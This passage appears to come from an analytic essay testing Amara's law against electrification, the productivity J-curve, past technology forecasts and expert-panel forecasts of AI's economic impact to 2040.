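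The industries in the boom shared a new labour market as well as electricity. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Firms became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright attribute the boom to electrification and this new labour market together. The forty-year delay depended on wages, interest in new buildings and the price of power, and could have been longer or shorter under other conditions, so one can't assume the same delay for AI.

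### Why the measured gains come last

Firms have to spend heavily on reorganisation before a technology like electricity pays off, and official statistics miss most of what that spending produces. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, show how this distorts measured productivity. Economists usually calculate productivity growth as whatever growth in output is left over after they account for growth in inputs:

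productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

Measured productivity is misleading when workers produce something that isn't counted as output. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year, and ignore its machines. The firm moves ten workers to redesigning its processes around a new technology. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten workers are building something valuable. When they finish, they return to production, and the 100 workers make 115 units a year. Measured productivity jumps by 28%, although output is only 15% higher than at the start. Part of that 15% is a return on the earlier investment rather than a free gain in efficiency.

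Plotted over time, the error in measured productivity falls and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J. After adjusting for unmeasured investment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure, with software accounting for most of the difference. They found that AI's effect on the figures was still small but growing.

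Their method complicates a test of Amara's law because it infers the hidden investment from share prices, on the reasoning that a firm worth much more than its visible assets must own valuable invisible ones. If investors expect too much of a new technology, the method will count some of their optimism as capital. The early part of the curve also looks much the same whether or not the technology eventually succeeds, since in both cases people put in a lot of work and get little from it.

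### From a delay to a forecasting error

The history of electrification shows what happened, *E*(*h*), but testing Amara's law also requires knowing what people expected, *F*(*h*), and David's figures don't include forecasts from the 1880s. A delay leads people to overestimate a technology's short-run effects only if they fail to allow for it, and it doesn't by itself explain why they would underestimate the long-run effects.

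An example shows what else must be true for Amara's law to hold. Suppose someone in 1881 expected every factory to replace steam with electric motors by 1900, for a total gain of 10 units, and foresaw no other use. Suppose that in the 1920s owners learned to redesign their factories, which raised the gain from full adoption to 30. The adoption shares below are approximately real, but the gains are invented.

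| Year | Electric share of factory power | Gain from full adoption | Actual gain | Forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 5% | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 1919 | 50% | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 1929 | 80% | 30 | 24 | 10 |

The forecast is too high at first because adoption is slow, and too low later because nobody foresaw the redesign. If nobody had found a better way to use the motors, the actual gain would have risen toward 10 without ever passing the forecast. Amara's law therefore applies only to technologies that spread more slowly than people expect and also turn out to have uses they didn't foresee, and many technologies meet only the first condition.

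### Old forecasts, scored

In 1967 the futurist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred innovations they considered "very likely" by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each forecast's accuracy on a five-point scale. About 45% had an average rating good enough to count as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst.

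Kahn and Wiener had expected to do far better, writing that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers a milder reading of this remark but finds it less plausible. Kahn and Wiener's book also separately listed "less likely" innovations, with chances of up to about 83%, so they must have thought the main hundred were more likely than that. Muehlhauser adds that many of the forecasts were ambiguous and nobody knows how other experts of 1967 would have done.

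The forecasters expected too much change within thirty-three years, which is a long run by most standards, so their record counts against the second half of Amara's law. But a list of predicted inventions is a poor way to find underestimates, because forecasters can't list inventions they haven't thought of. The judges also rated whether each innovation had happened, not how much difference it made. Kahn and Wiener could be rated correct for predicting computers in every business even if they greatly underestimated what businesses would do with them.

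The economist John Kay wrote in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that a person in 1966 who extended past progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened. Such a person would have expected too little only in electronics. Automated grocery stores had become feasible by 1998, but people didn't want them, so a correct forecast of the technology would still have been wrong about its effect.

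AI depends on electronics, so Kay's exception may fit it better than his rule. Albright suggests that progress continues in some fields partly because falling costs let more people experiment, and their discoveries reduce costs further. This may be happening with AI, though costs also fell for some of the technologies that disappointed.

Manufacturing forecasts also had a mixed record. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) reviewed five decades of American forecasts. Systems for integrating factory operations fell short of expectations in the 1980s, while adoption of the internet in the 1990s greatly exceeded them. The internet fits Amara's law particularly poorly, because people underestimated how quickly it would spread.

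### Why remembered examples fit

The consulting firm Gartner's popular "hype cycle" model resembles Amara's law. In the model, expectations for a new technology rise to a peak, collapse, and then recover as people learn to use it. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016), a review written nearly two decades after Gartner introduced the model, notes that businesses took an interest in it before scholars did.

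In 2024 The Economist, building on work by the investor Michael Mullany, tried to test the hype cycle with Gartner's own records, which place dozens of technologies at different stages. It reported that enthusiasm for many technologies collapsed and hasn't meaningfully returned, including Web3, carbon nanotubes and the idea that everyone would own a 3D printer. Other technologies rose steadily. The records are a weak test because they measure the mood around a technology, as Gartner judged it, rather than the technology's effects.

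Amara's law seems much more reliable than it is when people choose examples after the outcomes are known. Suppose a hundred technologies all disappoint at first, then twenty exceed expectations and the other eighty fade away. The law's short-run half holds for all hundred, but its long-run half holds for only twenty. Someone explaining today's important technologies will naturally choose from those twenty and find that both halves hold every time. Brooks used GPS and computers as examples, and both are famous because they succeeded. Hardly anyone would illustrate the law with nuclear mining, which also disappointed in the short run.

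A fair test of Amara's law would start with a list of technologies chosen when they were new and forecasts of their effects at fixed dates. None of these studies quite does that. Albright had such a list but judged whether the technologies occurred, not what effects they had. Gartner's records include expectations but not effects. This evidence suggests that Amara's law describes how some important technologies developed, but it gives little reason to assume that a new one will develop the same way.

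### The case that AI will spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that AI's effects will take a long time to arrive. They divide the path to an effect into four steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt the products, and adoption spreads through society as laws and habits adjust. Each step has its own limit on how fast it can go. Better models directly speed up the first step, but most of the benefits and harms come from the later ones.

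In both of their examples, progress was slow because people had to learn from actual use, which a better algorithm couldn't replace. Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the clues it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then a warning was useless. Developers of self-driving cars needed over two decades because they couldn't safely put a car on many more roads until it had been shown to be safe on a few.

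Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on 10 November 2026, after a year of very rapid progress. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. They also think people can reduce the obstacles. For instance, if AI discovers drugs faster than hospitals can test them, the next question is how to speed up trials. This makes the argument more useful but less firm as a forecast, because a delay that governments can shorten has no fixed length.

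### The reply that AI can do the adapting

AI might do much of the work of reorganizing businesses to make the best use of it, whereas an electric motor couldn't design a factory. Agents can already write the software that connects a model to a company's records, and more capable ones might redesign the company's procedures or train its staff. AI also reaches customers through computers and networks they already have. If AI speeds up research, it might find ways around the physical obstacles. Companies wouldn't need to do much retraining if automated AI research soon led to billions of agents that outperform the best people at almost everything, which Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks could happen.

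How much this shortens the delay depends mainly on the steps AI *can't* speed up. Suppose adoption would ordinarily take *D* years of steps done one after another, and AI makes a share *s* of that time pass *k* times faster. Then

new delay = *D* × (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

With the forty years that electricity took, the results are:

| Share of the delay AI can speed up | Ten times faster | A hundred times faster |
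|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22 years | 20 years |
| 90% | 7.6 years | 4.4 years |

If half the delay consists of clinical trials, construction and legislation that AI can't speed up, making AI ten times faster again saves only two years. Raising *s*, the share of the delay that AI can speed up, from 50% to 90% saves over fourteen. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about *s*, which can't be inferred from faster progress on benchmarks. It surely differs by industry too, since a software company can change its methods much faster than a hospital can.

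### What the data show so far

People adopted generative AI quickly but at first used it little. By August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But Narayanan and Kapoor note that it was used in only 0.5–3.5% of working hours, and the estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125–0.875%. Dividing the gain by the share of hours implies that an hour of work with AI produced about 25% more.

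Tetlock and Karger report that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the 2025 level. If AI raises output by 25% in each of those hours, productivity would be roughly 4.5% higher in 2030 than without AI, compared with 1.1% higher in 2025. That would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, a considerable boost but much smaller than the one American factories got in the 1920s. It could be larger if better models raise the gain per hour, or if people use AI more than the panel expected.

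Evidence about AI's effect on jobs was still contradictory in early 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) cites a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall but no link to whether employers had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. AI companies' revenue was growing fast, but in October 2026 Todd still found no large effect on GDP or employment.

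These results fit the slow-adoption argument, since spending on AI has run well ahead of its measurable effects. They are weaker evidence about what would happen once general intelligence exists, because the reply to that argument depends on agents that can do most of the adapting themselves, and those may only just be appearing. The J-curve also predicts weak productivity figures before a boom. A more useful test would be whether firms that hand their reorganisation to AI agents finish it much sooner than similar firms that don't.

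### What the expert panel expects by 2040

The panel's forecasts of AI's impact are closer to the subject of Amara's law than any forecast of an arrival date. They use the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards, a "technology of the decade", are at level 7. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how likely AI was to reach each level by 2040. The average answers for the top three were:

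| Level | Comparable to | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Experts gave AI a 70% chance of matching or exceeding electricity by 2040, eighteen years after ChatGPT. Electricity took about twice that long to transform factories after the first generating stations opened, so the experts seem to expect AI to spread faster.

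The ratings had risen since the institute first asked in the summer of 2025. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%. But about 74% of people stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% went more than a level higher and 11% more than a level lower. The forecast chance of level 9 or higher was 32% in the first round (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025) and 35% in the second.

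One upward revision doesn't show that the earlier forecasts were too low, since new evidence should sometimes raise a good forecast. A long series of upward revisions would suggest that the panel had been underestimating AI's impact, because forecasters who can predict that they will raise their estimate next year should raise it now.

The same experts' figures imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If the average and median answers are comparable, the panel puts at least half of its probability on AI becoming as important as electricity without AGI.

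### General intelligence soon, large effects late

Some economists expect slow effects even if AI becomes extremely capable within a few years. Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists to imagine a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive, and operates robots that can work in any home or factory. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. Their median forecast for American economic growth in 2050 was 3.5% a year under the scenario, compared with 2.5% when they weren't told to assume any scenario.

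An extra percentage point of annual growth makes the economy only about 5% larger after five years, but about 25% larger after 23. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the study, lists the economists' reasons for expecting so little growth. Several cited the decades that passed before electricity and computers raised productivity. Others mentioned the time it takes to build power plants and data centres, or an ageing population.

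The economists' position is coherent, but their forecast looks too cautious for a world in which robots can do nearly any factory job, since the robots could presumably help build the power plants. The economists were unsure themselves, with a typical 80% range of 1% to 7% growth for 2050. Karger and colleagues also cite a paper by Erdil and Besiroglu that gives roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. The study also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do, rather than of how soon it would arrive. The date by which someone expects AGI is therefore a fairly poor guide to when they expect it to transform the economy.

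The same point holds for probabilities. If large effects come only from AGI and always arrive *L* years after it, the chance of large effects within *t* years is *P*(*t* − *L*), or zero if *t* is less than *L*. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance within ten years, with the same chance each year until it arrives:

| Delay after AGI | Large effects within 10 years | Large effects within 100 years |
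|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | Over 99% |
| 5 years | 37% | Over 99% |
| 15 years | 0% | Over 99% |

The person in the last row thinks AGI will probably arrive within the decade. They see no chance of large effects in that time, but think such effects are almost certain within the century. Someone who saw only the two estimates for large effects might think this person was sceptical about AGI.
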